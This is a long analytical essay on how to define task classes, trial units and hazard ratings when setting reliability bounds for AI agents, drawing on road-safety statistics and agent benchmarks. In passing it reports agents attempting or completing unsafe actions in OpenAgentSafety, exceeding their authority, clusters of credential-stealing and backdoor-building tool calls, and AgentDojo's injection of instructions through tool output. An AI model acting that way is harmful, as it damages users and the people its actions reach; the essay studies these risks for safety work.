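A team can reduce the testing that fine division requires by letting similar classes share evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do this with a hierarchical model, which divides a language model's work into domains, such as coding and law, and each domain into subdomains, such as Python and C++. Each subdomain has its own success rate, but the hierarchical model treats the rates within a domain as draws from one distribution. That distribution has a mean and a concentration, which measures how tightly the subdomains' rates cluster around the mean. The concentration has the same effect as adding extra trials, at the mean success rate, to every subdomain's record. The estimate for a subdomain therefore starts near the domain's mean and moves toward the subdomain's own observed rate as results accumulate.

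Suppose the shop has tested several kinds of refund, and the results support a mean failure rate of 0.5% with a concentration of 200. A new kind of refund then starts as though it already had 200 trials and one failure. If these two values are right, 100 clean trials of its own, instead of 299, are enough for 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. Testing 332 classes would then take 33,200 trials instead of about 99,300, plus the testing used to estimate the shared distribution.

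Pooling reduces the number of trials needed only if the new class resembles the others. If the new kind of refund is unusual and fails 2% of the time, it has a 13% chance of passing a test that requires 100 trials without a failure, compared with 0.2% for a test that requires 299. Pooling is therefore most dangerous for unusual classes, which are the ones a task bound most needs to catch.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that subdomains are related because they draw on the same model competencies, and that domains such as coding and law are independent because they draw on different ones. This is plausible for Python and C++ but less obvious for O*NET's groups, which reflect similarities between people's jobs. Because the two values in the shop's example are also uncertain, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a range of results from a range of starting assumptions. *More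 Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which uses the same kind of shared distribution, states that its range reflects only doubt about the starting assumptions, not the uncertainty from having few trials.

### The reference class problem

Pooling also requires someone to decide which class a request belongs to. Suppose a customer writes in Portuguese to return a 45-dollar order that she paid for with a gift card. The shop's records show that the agent mishandles 0.5% of refunds under 50 dollars, 3% of requests in Portuguese and 6% of gift-card refunds. Her request belongs to all three classes, none of which contains another, and nothing about it determines which error rate to use. The records include only two earlier requests in Portuguese about gift cards, too few to estimate a rate.

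Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, who understood probability as long-run frequency, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is good advice for a drafter, but it doesn't settle the customer's case, because the three classes with reliable statistics only overlap and none is the narrowest. Someone also has to decide how much data is enough to be reliable. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other leading interpretations of probability face the same problem, so the shop can't avoid it by asking experts how confident they feel.

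The shop needs a class on which to base a permission, not the one true probability for this request. It has to be able to recognise the class before the agent acts, which allows "requests in Portuguese" but excludes "requests from customers who turn out to be lying". The requests in the class should be capable of similar harms, since one permission will cover them all, and there must be enough records to support the failure rate that the shop has promised. The shop should also choose the class before looking at the failure rates, because anyone who tries enough ways of dividing the records will find one that makes the agent look good. If several classes still qualify, the cautious choice is the one with the highest failure rate, which here is gift-card refunds at 6%.

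The shop also handles thousands of requests, so if two ways of classifying them predict very different failure rates for the same large group, the shop can test the agent on that group and see which prediction is wrong.

### Choosing between the call, the turn and the session

A count of 299 trials means little unless we define a trial. A single refund might take one session, three turns and twelve tool calls, where a turn is one message from the user and everything the agent does before replying. Accurate labels would be "handling refunds" for the whole session, "updating customer records" for the turn in which the customer gives a new address, and "programming" for the call in which the agent runs a short script to add up the amounts.

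The choice of unit has already affected published figures. In *Learning curves*, coding's share of the traffic on Anthropic's developer interface grew, but the traffic did not become noticeably more concentrated in a few tasks, because Anthropic labelled each of Claude Code's small calls separately. Labelling whole pieces of work would probably have made the same traffic look more concentrated.

The unit matters even more for failure rates. If an agent fails on 1% of tool calls and makes 30 calls per session, about 26% of sessions will contain at least one failure, assuming failures are independent. An advertised success rate of 99% could therefore describe an excellent agent or a very poor one, depending on whether it is measured per session or per call. Srivastava asks for every rate to be reported with its unit, such as a request, session, transaction or decision.

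The session is usually the best unit for counting evidence. Calls within a session share the same instructions and files, and an agent that looks up the wrong order at the start will probably get the later calls wrong too. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) represents this with a hidden state that changes during a session and affects the chance of success on each task. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues count whole tasks, each in a fresh session without memory of earlier ones, and say that workflows in which one task depends on another through memory or tools violate their assumptions. If an agent keeps notes between sessions, the sessions also depend on one another, so testers have to reset the notes or accept fewer independent trials than sessions.

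The call is a better unit for controlling harm, because the money leaves the account at a single call. Srivastava observes that an agent can give a correct final answer after exceeding its authority along the way. To account for this, the shop can count each session as a trial and record it as failed if any call in it did something forbidden.

Assigning one label to a whole session takes little effort but is crude. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes a system that reads the user's first message and assigns the session to one of six types, such as summarisation, e-mail or code execution, each with a minimum set of tools. In about 12% of sessions, the classifier is not confident enough, so the type is "Unknown" and the agent can only read. This is a sensible default, but if a customer starts with "hello" and then asks for a refund, the agent might be unable to issue it.

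### A rule for splitting and merging classes

Before testing, the drafter should write down what counts as a failure, the unit, the highest acceptable failure rate, and the smallest difference in success that would justify separate classes. Ten percentage points is a reasonable starting value for that difference.

1. Start with the broadest class that the organisation is willing to name, such as customer service.
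2. Split off any part that can cause a kind of harm that the rest cannot, such as paying out money.
3. Compare the success rates of the remaining parts, and split them where the difference is larger than the stated amount and too large to be chance.
4. Count the independent trials for each part. For a 1% limit, keep a part as its own class if it has 299 clean sessions, or fewer if there is a good argument for pooling.
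5. Merge any part that lacks this evidence with a neighbour that has the same hazards, and apply the worse of the two failure rates to both. If there is no such neighbour, leave the part out of the bound or require a person's approval for it.

Splitting tasks by hazard comes first because a rare but serious harm would hardly show up in a comparison of success rates, and the drafter can often identify it from the agent's tools alone. Comparing success rates takes a lot of evidence. *Physical AI* estimates that reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials in each group. Detecting a five-point difference would take roughly four times as many.

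Results from Milletarì and Kundu show how the rule works on real data. They tested a language model on about 100 tasks in each of five business scenarios, before and after further training.

| Scenario | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 64.0% | 67.9% |
| Booking | 53.4% | 62.7% |
| Car insurance | 47.9% | 56.5% |
| Banking support | 47.9% | 62.4% |
| Consulting services | 45.7% | 54.5% |

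Before the training, the success rate in retail was more than ten points higher than in any other scenario, and the other four were within eight points of one another. Applying the rule to success rates alone would put retail in its own class and keep the other four together, although retail's lead over booking was only about twice its standard error. Banking support and consulting services had almost the same success rates, but the hazard step should already have separated them. The rates measure task completion, so they count harmless failures too, and some of the differences may come from how hard the benchmark's designers made each scenario.

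After the training, retail was only about five points ahead of booking and banking support, so the reason for separating it from them no longer applied. The highest and lowest scenarios still differed by 13 points, but there was no longer an obvious dividing line. Road types do not have this problem, since a motorway remains a motorway when the manufacturer updates the car's software. A drafter who uses success rates to define task classes has to record the model version with them and repeat steps 3 to 5 when the model changes. Srivastava's proposed default is stricter about the evidence. After a major update, any test result that depended critically on the old model becomes invalid, and the claim it supported goes back to "Unresolved".

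## Checking whether the task class predicts the hazards

A drafter who has followed this rule still has to check whether the resulting classes predict the harm they are meant to limit. Every activity has a hazard profile, meaning the kinds of harm it can cause and how likely and severe each one is. If a permitted class includes activities with very different profiles, the drafter learns little from the class about what could go wrong. For vehicles, road type does predict the hazards, and police records show how well.

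### What road type predicts

The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025) gives these figures for 2024, except for the last column, which is deaths divided by all casualties.

| Road type | Share of traffic | Deaths per billion vehicle miles | All casualties per billion vehicle miles | Casualties who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 21% | 1.3 | 72 | 1.8% |
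| Roads in rural areas | 45% | 6.3 | 287 | 2.2% |
| Roads in urban areas | 35% | 4.7 | 675 | 0.7% |

Motorways have the fewest deaths and the fewest casualties per mile. Rural roads have almost five times as many deaths per mile as motorways. Urban roads have more than twice as many casualties per mile as rural roads, but a casualty on a rural road is about three times as likely to die, so rural roads have more deaths per mile. So even for roads, the ranking of hazards depends on whether the person asking cares more about deaths or injuries.

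Differences in death rates between types of road can last for decades. *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2026), a fact sheet from NHTSA, the US federal road-safety regulator, reports 1.56 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in rural areas in 2024 and 1.01 in urban areas. The rural rate was higher in every year from 2015, although it fell from 2.4 times the urban rate to 1.5 times. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Motor Vehicle Fatalities, Vehicle-Miles, and Associated Rates by Highway Functional System* has older figures that divide rural roads into four classes. In every year listed from 1980 until the late 2000s, interstates had the lowest death rate, followed by other arterial roads, collector roads and local roads, even though all four rates fell by 40% to 55% over that time.

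The order of the rates carries over between countries better than the rates do. The American urban rate is equivalent to 10.1 deaths per billion miles, well above the British rate for rural roads. However, the two countries define urban and rural differently, and the American figures include motorways in both categories.

Physical features explain much of this. The separation of opposing traffic that UN Regulation 157 requires also makes motorways safer for human drivers, according to Driving for Better Business' *Driving for Work*. Brake, a British road-safety charity, says on its *rural roads* page that many rural roads are narrow, with blind bends and few safe places to pass. NHTSA's figures fit this account. Crashes in which a vehicle crossed a line or left the road caused 63% of rural deaths and 36% of urban ones, while 72% of deaths at intersections happened in urban areas. Euronews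 (2026) also lists slower ambulance arrival among the reasons for the higher risk outside towns.

British police can record several contributing factors for each collision. Among fatal collisions with at least one recorded factor, speed appeared in 59% and the road itself in only 13%. One plausible reading is that drivers make mistakes everywhere and the type of road largely determines how much harm a mistake does. A tired driver who drifts to the right on a British motorway hits a barrier, but on a country road he may hit an oncoming lorry. The similar question for an agent is whether the task class determines what a mistake can affect.

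Road type also leaves much of the variation in collision risk unexplained. The Rees Jeffreys Road Fund's *Supporting Document 8 Safety Management on the MRN* (2023), which covers 8,000 miles of major British roads, reports that collision risk varies considerably both between road types and among similar roads, and that fairly cheap improvements have moved some sections from a high risk rating to a low-to-medium one. To do as well as road type, task classes must have large differences in hazards that persist from year to year and have a known cause, but they don't have to predict hazards perfectly.

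### Anthropic's scores for a million tool calls

AI agents have no equivalent of a national accident record, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) offers a partial substitute. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public developer interface and had Claude rate each one for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant that an error would have no consequences, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score meant that it seemed to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged the risk and autonomy scores in each.

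Most of the results are reassuring. Only 0.8% of the actions, about 8,000 calls, looked irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

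Nine of the clusters that Anthropic published appear below. Anthropic chose them for their high average risk or autonomy, so they are not typical. The division into software work and other work is not Anthropic's.

| Work | Cluster | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Checking automatically that systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Software | Testing security by stealing credentials under cover of ordinary development | 3.3 | 8.3 |
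| Software | Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Software | Building hidden backdoors that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Other | Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Other | Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Other | Responding to fire emergencies | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Other | Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Other | Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |

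Risk scores within software work run from 1.1 to 6.0, a wider range than the scores for all the other work in the table. A company that permits "coding" permits everything in the first four rows unless it adds another condition to the rule. A more ordinary contrast is between deploying a fix to a live application, which scores 3.6, and making a small edit to code. Anthropic mentions minor code changes as an example of low autonomy but publishes no risk score for them. The scale begins at 1, so the gap can't be more than 2.6 points. The lines of code might be identical in the two cases, but a mistake in the edit breaks a copy on the developer's own computer, while a mistake in the deployment breaks the shop's checkout page.

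Responding to fires and deploying bug fixes received the same risk score, although their hazards are different. A single score gives some indication of how bad a mistake might be, but not what kind of harm it would cause, which a hazard profile has to include.

These scores are less reliable than a count of deaths. Claude assigned them without fixed criteria for each level, and Anthropic recommends using them only to compare actions with one another. If Claude tends to rate anything medical as dangerous, that tendency explains part of the apparent link between medicine and risk.

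Anthropic also had to examine each call separately, because it can't reliably group calls on its developer interface into sessions. An agent that exports a customer list and then emails a file to an outside address makes two calls that might each look routine.

Some of the actions may never have really happened. Anthropic can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades went through, and it believes that many of the attempts to steal data were security tests. This affects the comparison above, because without the backdoor cluster the highest software score is 3.6, lower than the scores for medical records and laboratory chemicals. The case that scores vary widely within coding then depends more on the difference between a private copy and a live system.

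All the traffic came from one provider, in late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic dropped clusters with too few calls or customers, so the rarest uses are missing. Sampling by tool call gives extra weight to work that needs many calls, such as repeated file edits, and it counts renaming a variable the same as paying an invoice.

The figures for safeguards are probably too high as well. When Anthropic's staff checked the labels by hand, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but sometimes reported a person who wasn't there. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and in 67% of calls on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both examples are coding tasks, so a drafter can't infer from the class how closely people supervise the agent.

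### Measuring how much a grouping explains

A drafter can put a number on how well any grouping predicts risk. Give each action a risk score, take the distance between each score and the overall average, square the distances and add them up. That is the total variation. Then do the same with the distance between each score and the average of its own group, which gives the variation left over inside the groups. The share that the grouping explains is

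explained share = 1 − (variation inside groups ÷ total variation).

Statisticians call this eta squared. It is 0 if all the groups have the same average score and 1 if the actions within each group all have the same score.

The six scores below are invented to show the method.

| Task class | Only reads or drafts | Changes something |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Suggest an edit: 1 | Deploy to the live site: 4 |
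| Customer support | Draft a reply: 2 | Pay a refund: 5 |
| Data analysis | Summarise a spreadsheet: 1 | Overwrite a database: 5 |

The overall average is 3. The squared distances from it are 4, 1, 1, 4, 4 and 4, so the total variation is 18.

The averages by task class are 2.5 for coding, 3.5 for support and 3 for analysis. The variation within those classes is 4.5, 4.5 and 8, which adds up to 17 of the total 18. Task class therefore explains 1/18 of the variation, or about 6%.

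In the other grouping, the three actions that only read or draft average 4/3, and the three that change something average 14/3. The variation within each group is 2/3, or 4/3 in total, so this grouping explains 1 − (4/3)/18, or about 93%, of the total variation.

The example is deliberately unfavourable to task class, since each class contains one mild action and one serious one. Sorting n actions into k groups at random explains (k − 1)/(n − 1) of the variation on average, which is 40% for six actions in three pairs. With O*NET's 332 intermediate activities as the groups, random sorting would explain 33% of the variation among 1,000 scored actions, which could be mistaken for real predictive power. With 100,000 actions, it would explain only 0.3%. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by calculating the group averages from one half of the data and testing how well they predict the other half.

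The explained share of variation also understates the importance of rare disasters. Suppose 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, and that they score 4 points higher than the rest on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point within each group. The variance between the groups is 0.008 × 0.992 × 4², or about 0.13, compared with 1 within them. Knowing whether an action is irreversible would then explain only 11% of the variation, even though that small group contains most of the actions anyone should worry about. So the drafter also needs to know what share of all serious harms a bound on the class would have prevented. The equivalent figure is easy to find for British roads, where motorways carry 21% of the traffic and account for 6% of the deaths. For agents, Anthropic's study gives coding's share of the calls but not its share of the harm.

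Circularity is harder to fix than either of these problems. A rater who notices that an action is irreversible will probably give it a higher risk score for that reason, so reversibility will seem to predict risk very well. Likewise, a rater who knows the work is medical may score it as riskier, which would make task class seem predictive too. Data on road deaths don't have this problem because deaths are recorded independently of the type of road.

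Better data would start with a random sample of real sessions from several providers, with tests and simulations removed. One group would assign each session's task class from the original request. A second group, who had seen neither the request nor the label, would record what went wrong, who bore the loss, how large it was and whether anyone undid it. The record would also list the agent's tools and the accounts it could access. The drafter could then calculate harms per thousand sessions for each class, the nearest equivalent of deaths per billion miles.

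This would take many sessions. Britain's motorway death rate for 2024 is based on 91 deaths in 70 billion vehicle miles, and with 91 events, chance alone produces a typical error of about 10%. If serious harm occurs once in 10,000 sessions, matching that precision would take roughly 900,000 sessions in each class. Anthropic could do a rougher version now just by publishing its domain and risk labels together, because it has already labelled the same sample of calls by both.

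### Safety benchmarks count failures by kind of harm

Benchmarks are an easier source of evidence, because testers can set up dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models as agents on 356 tasks. The agents worked in an isolated mock office, with a command line, a file system, a web browser, a Python interpreter and a chat tool for talking to simulated colleagues and customers. In some tasks the user wanted something harmful, in others a colleague did, and in others everyone meant well but the easiest way to do the job was unsafe.

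After each run, a script inspected the files, databases and websites for damage. A language model, GPT-4.1, also read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether it had behaved unsafely, including when it tried something harmful and failed. The percentages below count only runs in which the agent reached the dangerous part of the task. Between 35% and 49% of runs, depending on the model, failed before that point, often because the agent couldn't navigate a website.

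| Model | Unsafe, according to the language-model judge | Unsafe, according to the script |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 51% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 62% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 33% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 32% |

The judge rated o3-mini the least safe model, but by the script's count o3-mini caused damage least often and GPT-5 most often. This is probably because weaker agents attempt harmful actions and fail, while stronger agents complete them. All seven models are old by now, but the counting problem still applies. If counting damage instead of attempts can reverse a ranking of models, it might also reverse a ranking of task classes, so a drafter should decide which to count before comparing classes.

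*OpenAgentSafety* groups its tasks into eight categories by the kind of harm they risk, including privacy breaches, data loss, financial loss and legal violations. The same harm can occur in different kinds of work. An agent might expose personal information while setting up a server, answering a customer or preparing the payroll. A drafter who sees a high failure rate under "privacy breach" therefore learns of a hazard but not which task class to exclude. Calculating failure rates by task class would require relabeling the 356 tasks.

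The 356 tasks might be too few to show whether failure rates differ between categories. Spread evenly over eight categories, they come to about 45 each, or roughly 27 after removing the runs that broke down early. A failure rate near 60% measured on 27 runs has a standard error of about 9 points, so two categories would have to differ by about 27 points before a tester could be fairly confident that the difference was real. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also wrote only 80 of the tasks by hand and had GPT-4o vary the social setting to produce the rest, so there are fewer independent trials than the total suggests.

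With so few trials, the order of the categories could change from one model to the next by chance. *OpenAgentSafety* therefore can't show whether, for example, customer service stays more hazardous than coding when the model changes. In Milletarì and Kundu's business scenarios, further training changed the middle of the order but not its ends, which hints that part of the order may persist, though those results measure completed tasks, not harm.

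Comparing failure rates across benchmarks doesn't solve this problem. *RedCode* tests coding agents and *OS-Harm* tests agents that operate a computer, according to the survey of related work in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026). If agents fail more often on one of them, the work may be more dangerous, or the tests may be harder. *AgentDojo* gives a drafter a better comparison because it uses the same kind of attack in four kinds of work: office tasks, Slack messages, travel and banking. The attack hides instructions in the text that a tool returns to the agent. Because this hazard comes from reading text that strangers can write, it probably depends on the agent's tools and sources at least as much as on its task class.

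ROGUE-AI, the main method in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, could be adapted to separate these influences. It recreates publicly reported incidents in which agents did damage during ordinary tasks, and uses matched controls to test whether a suspected cause contributed to the harm. For task classes, testers could give an agent permission to delete files in a coding task and in a customer-service task, then repeat both without that permission. If removing the permission prevents most of the harm in both, access matters more than class. If agents delete the wrong files far more often in customer service than in coding, the class matters as well.

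### What a task class adds to tools and reversibility

Two other predictors compete with task class for the drafter's attention: the tools that the agent has, and whether its actions can be undone.

The list of tools meets the requirement of being stated in advance, because an operator can read it before the agent starts, and software can enforce it. The list also limits how much harm the agent can do, as it did for the shop's agent with three tools. Most defences for agents work at the level of tools. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* mentions Progent, which controls privileges at each tool, and CaMeL, which tracks where data flows. But a tool can affect safety in ways that its name doesn't suggest. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found, as others had before, that giving an agent a web browser can make unsafe behaviour more likely by filling its working memory with page content. And a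 general-purpose agent with a command line can do so much harm that the list explains little of the difference between sessions.

Reversibility is more closely tied to harm, since a mistake that someone can undo usually does less damage. But it depends on the circumstances as much as on the action. Deleting a file, for example, is reversible only if there is a recent backup. Irreversible actions can also be low-risk. Nobody can unsend a meeting reminder, yet the cluster of meeting-reminder tasks had a risk score of 1.7 in Anthropic's study. Reversible mistakes can still do serious damage before someone fixes them, as when a website is down for an afternoon. A series of reversible steps can also have an irreversible result. The failures in *OpenAgentSafety* included individually safe steps that added up to an unsafe outcome.

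"Only reads or drafts" is a less reliable sign of low risk than the invented example suggested. In Anthropic's clusters, retrieving and displaying patients' medical records had a risk score of 4.4, higher than the score for deploying fixes to live applications, even though it only involves reading. The harm depends on who sees the record, so a hospital that sorted its agent's actions into reading and writing would wrongly class this one as safe.

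The task class carries information that the tool list lacks. The same database query can retrieve a patient's diagnosis or the price of a kettle, and an assessor has to know what the work is to tell whether it involves somebody's health. The task class also identifies which rules apply, which is why legislators use categories of work when they write lists of high-risk uses. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that models consistently struggled with risks that require an understanding of institutional norms. One of their examples of a legal violation is submitting an incorrect I-9, the form on which American employers verify that a new employee may work in the country. An assessor who knows that the agent will do personnel work can look for that hazard in advance, but a form-filling tool on its own would not suggest it.

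Task classes also differ in how quickly people notice mistakes. Anthropic observes that software is comparatively easy to test and review, because a developer can run the code and see whether it works, whereas checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. A failed test can reveal a bug within seconds, but a wrong figure in a medical summary may go unnoticed until a clinician repeats the work, and meanwhile other people act on it. Even a modest error rate is therefore more serious in such work than the same rate in coding. The difference is smaller when an agent deploys its own code without a test, or when an accountant's software rejects any entry that doesn't balance.

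Access and reversibility seem to predict how much damage one action can do better than task class does, while task class is better at predicting whom the action affects and how soon anyone will notice. The evidence for this is thin, consisting of a few clusters scored by a model and some reasoning that seems sound. Better data would allow a direct test of how much adding task class increases the share of harm that access and reversibility explain. In the invented example, adding task class to the division between reading and changing raises the explained share from 93% to 98%. If the increase in real data were that small, a drafter could drop the classes from the safety case and keep them only as convenient names.

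Until someone runs that test, it is safer to rate each task class by the worst action the agent's tools allow within it. Coding by an agent that can only edit and test a private copy would then be rated separately from coding by an agent that can deploy. Read-only work has to be rated by the information the agent can read, since a hospital that gives its agent read-only tools must still decide whose records it may open, and for whom.

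## Using benchmark results by domain as evidence

A hazard rating indicates how bad a mistake could be, but not how often the agent will make one. Measuring that frequency takes hundreds of test sessions for each class, so a published score is an attractive substitute. Many benchmarks publish a domain split, a separate score for each subject area or type of work. For example, a shop might cite an agent's 85% pass rate on a benchmark's retail tasks to support the claim that the agent is reliable enough at customer service.

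The score supports the claim only if four conditions hold. The benchmark's tasks must resemble what the shop's customers will ask. There must be enough tasks to make the score precise. The tests must accept correct work and reject bad work. The agent tested must be the one the shop deploys, with the same model, instructions and tools. A car maker seeking approval under UN Regulation 157 must meet similar conditions, but there a technical service drives a vehicle of the type being approved on permitted roads, which satisfies much of the first and last conditions.

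### Customer service in four industries

The benchmark closest to the shop's work is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. It simulates an online shop and an airline. In each task, an agent talks to a customer played by a second language model with a hidden script. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools that read or change the simulated company's database. Retail has 115 tasks and 15 tools, seven of which change the database, and airline has 50 tasks and 13 tools. The agent passes if the final database matches the one correct result and its replies contain the facts the customer needed. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, passed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. That gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

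*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telephone support. The customer also has tools, such as the airplane-mode switch on a simulated phone, and the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. A program combined small faults into 2,285 possible tasks, and the researchers kept 114. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added banking, with 97 tasks and 698 documents. The agent has to search the documents for the relevant policy, and some of its tools are mentioned only there. A task needs 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls on average.

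| Domain | Tasks | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 115 | 61% (GPT-4o) | above 80% |
| Airline | 50 | 35% (GPT-4o) | above 80% |
| Telecom | 114 | 34% (GPT-4.1) | 99.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Banking | 97 | 25.5% (GPT-5.2) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) |

The later retail and airline figures come from Sierra's web page *τ-knowledge*, which reports that leading models routinely score above 80% in those domains. The telecom figure comes from LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a page that collects scores. The banking figure comes from the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page by Artificial Analysis, which runs the tests itself.

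All four domains are customer service, and O*NET's broader activities would hardly separate them. A company that permitted "customer service" because of the telecom score would therefore badly overestimate how well agents handle bank accounts, though the score would be about right for faulty phones. Finding the right document is only part of the difficulty with banking. Even when Shi and colleagues gave each agent exactly the documents it needed, the best score was 39.7%.

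Success rates also vary widely within a domain. In telecom, GPT-4.1 averaged 34%, but its success fell close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. It must have done much better than 34% on short tasks, so the spread within telecom was comparable to the 40-point gap between telecom and retail. Restoring phone service took 2.3 actions on average, while repairing picture messages took 6.0. For this model, the number of actions a task needed probably predicted success as well as its domain did.

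A drafter who excludes the hardest domain also wants it to stay the hardest. It didn't:

| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.8% | 49.2% | 66% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 62.8% | 56.3% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 62.6% | 66% | 95% |

The first row is from Barres and colleagues, and the others are from Wizwand's *Agentic Reasoning on TauBench V2*, another page of collected scores, so the test set-ups may differ. Nemotron's three scores are so close that chance could account for their order. Qwen's telecom score is nearly 30 points above its other two, which chance can't explain. Changes to the tests may explain some of the movement, since *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training agents, mentions more than 75 corrections to the 165 airline and retail tasks. Even so, a 2025 rule barring agents from phone support because it was the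 hardest domain would have been out of date within a year.

### Scores by occupation, job role and project

The τ family covers one kind of work in several industries, while *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, at least 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each. A model receives a request, often with files attached, and returns a document, spreadsheet, drawing or similar product. Other professionals in the same occupation compare it with a human expert's version without knowing which is which. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of cases.

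The results differ by domain. In government, retail trade and wholesale trade, the strongest models nearly matched the experts, while in some occupations every model did badly. This is the best sign in these benchmarks that some kinds of work are harder for models in general, although all seven models date from 2024 and 2025. But success also depended on task length and file type, which a drafter who knows only the occupation would miss. It peaked on tasks that take an expert under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Claude led on every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 did best.

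The shared label "retail" is a poor reason for the shop to treat the good *GDPval* results in retail trade as evidence about an agent that answers its customers. *GDPval* leaves out tasks that involve communication between individuals, personal information or proprietary software, and the shop's agent would have to handle all of these. Its retail tasks are office work done by people in retailing, while the retail tasks in *τ-bench* are conversations about orders.

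A win rate against a human expert is also different from a success rate. When graders reviewed the work on which GPT-5 had lost, they most often found it acceptable but weaker than the expert's. They rated about 29% of the losing work bad or worse, including roughly 3% of the losing work that they rated catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. GPT-5 lost about six comparisons in ten, so a little under 2% of all its work was catastrophic. For a drafter with a 1% limit on serious failures, that figure matters more than the win rate. Newer results are harder to use because Artificial Analysis ranks current models on these tasks with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, which measure how models compare with one another and not how often their work is fit to use.

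Extending coverage to more occupations is slow. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 further occupations. The tasks are longer, with a median of 4 hours against 2.34 for the public *GDPval* tasks, and have six reference files where *GDPval* typically has one. With an average of about 2.3 tasks per occupation, the results can help show whether earlier findings generalise, but there are too few tasks to score performance in any one job.

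*TheAgentCompany* (2024) sorts its tasks by job role within one simulated software company. Agents do software engineering, project management and financial analysis, and they browse, write code and message simulated colleagues. This helps a drafter compare roles, because they share one workplace, whereas each domain in the τ benchmarks has its own tools and policy. A difference in scores between roles is therefore more likely to come from the work itself. The published scores are too old to show how current agents perform, so a company would have to run the tasks again.

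*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses freelance projects, which are closer to what a client would buy. Since a project can combine research, design and writing, a score for a type of project covers all of that work together, and a failure doesn't show which part the agent did badly. OSWorld 2.0 tests computer use, a label that describes how the agent works. An agent may operate a spreadsheet through the screen to prepare a payroll or to plan a wedding. A good score supports a claim that the agent can operate the software, but the drafter still needs separate evidence that it can do the payroll.

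The ranking of categories can also change from one model to the next. *GUIDEBENCH* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,272 tasks to measure how well models follow written rules in seven kinds of work. GPT-4o scored 100% on customer conversations and 13% on mathematics. Mathematics was also the weakest category for the other leading models, but the order of the rest varied. Checking content against audit rules was among GPT-4o's best categories, at 97%, but was the second worst for OpenAI's o1, at 73%.

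### How precise a domain score is

Suppose an agent passes 40 of 50 tasks. The observed rate is 80%, but a different 50 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different rate. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For small samples a good choice is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.8 and n = 50, the numerator is 0.838 ± 0.117 and the denominator is 1.077, so the interval runs from about 67% to 89%, which means the agent might fail anywhere from one request in nine to one in three.

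The same 80% is worth much more or less depending on the size of the domain:

| Tasks passed | 95% interval | A domain of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% | One occupation in the public *GDPval* tasks |
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% | Telehealth in τ-trait |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% | Airline in *τ-bench* |
| 92 of 115 | 72% to 86% | Retail in *τ-bench* |

τ-trait is a variant of *τ-bench* with more varied customers. According to *CAST* (2026), it has 120 retail tasks, 60 airline, 20 telehealth and 18 telecom, so its newest domains are also its least precise. Professional fields fare no better. Artificial Analysis describes a legal benchmark with 120 tasks in 24 areas of practice, an average of five for each area.

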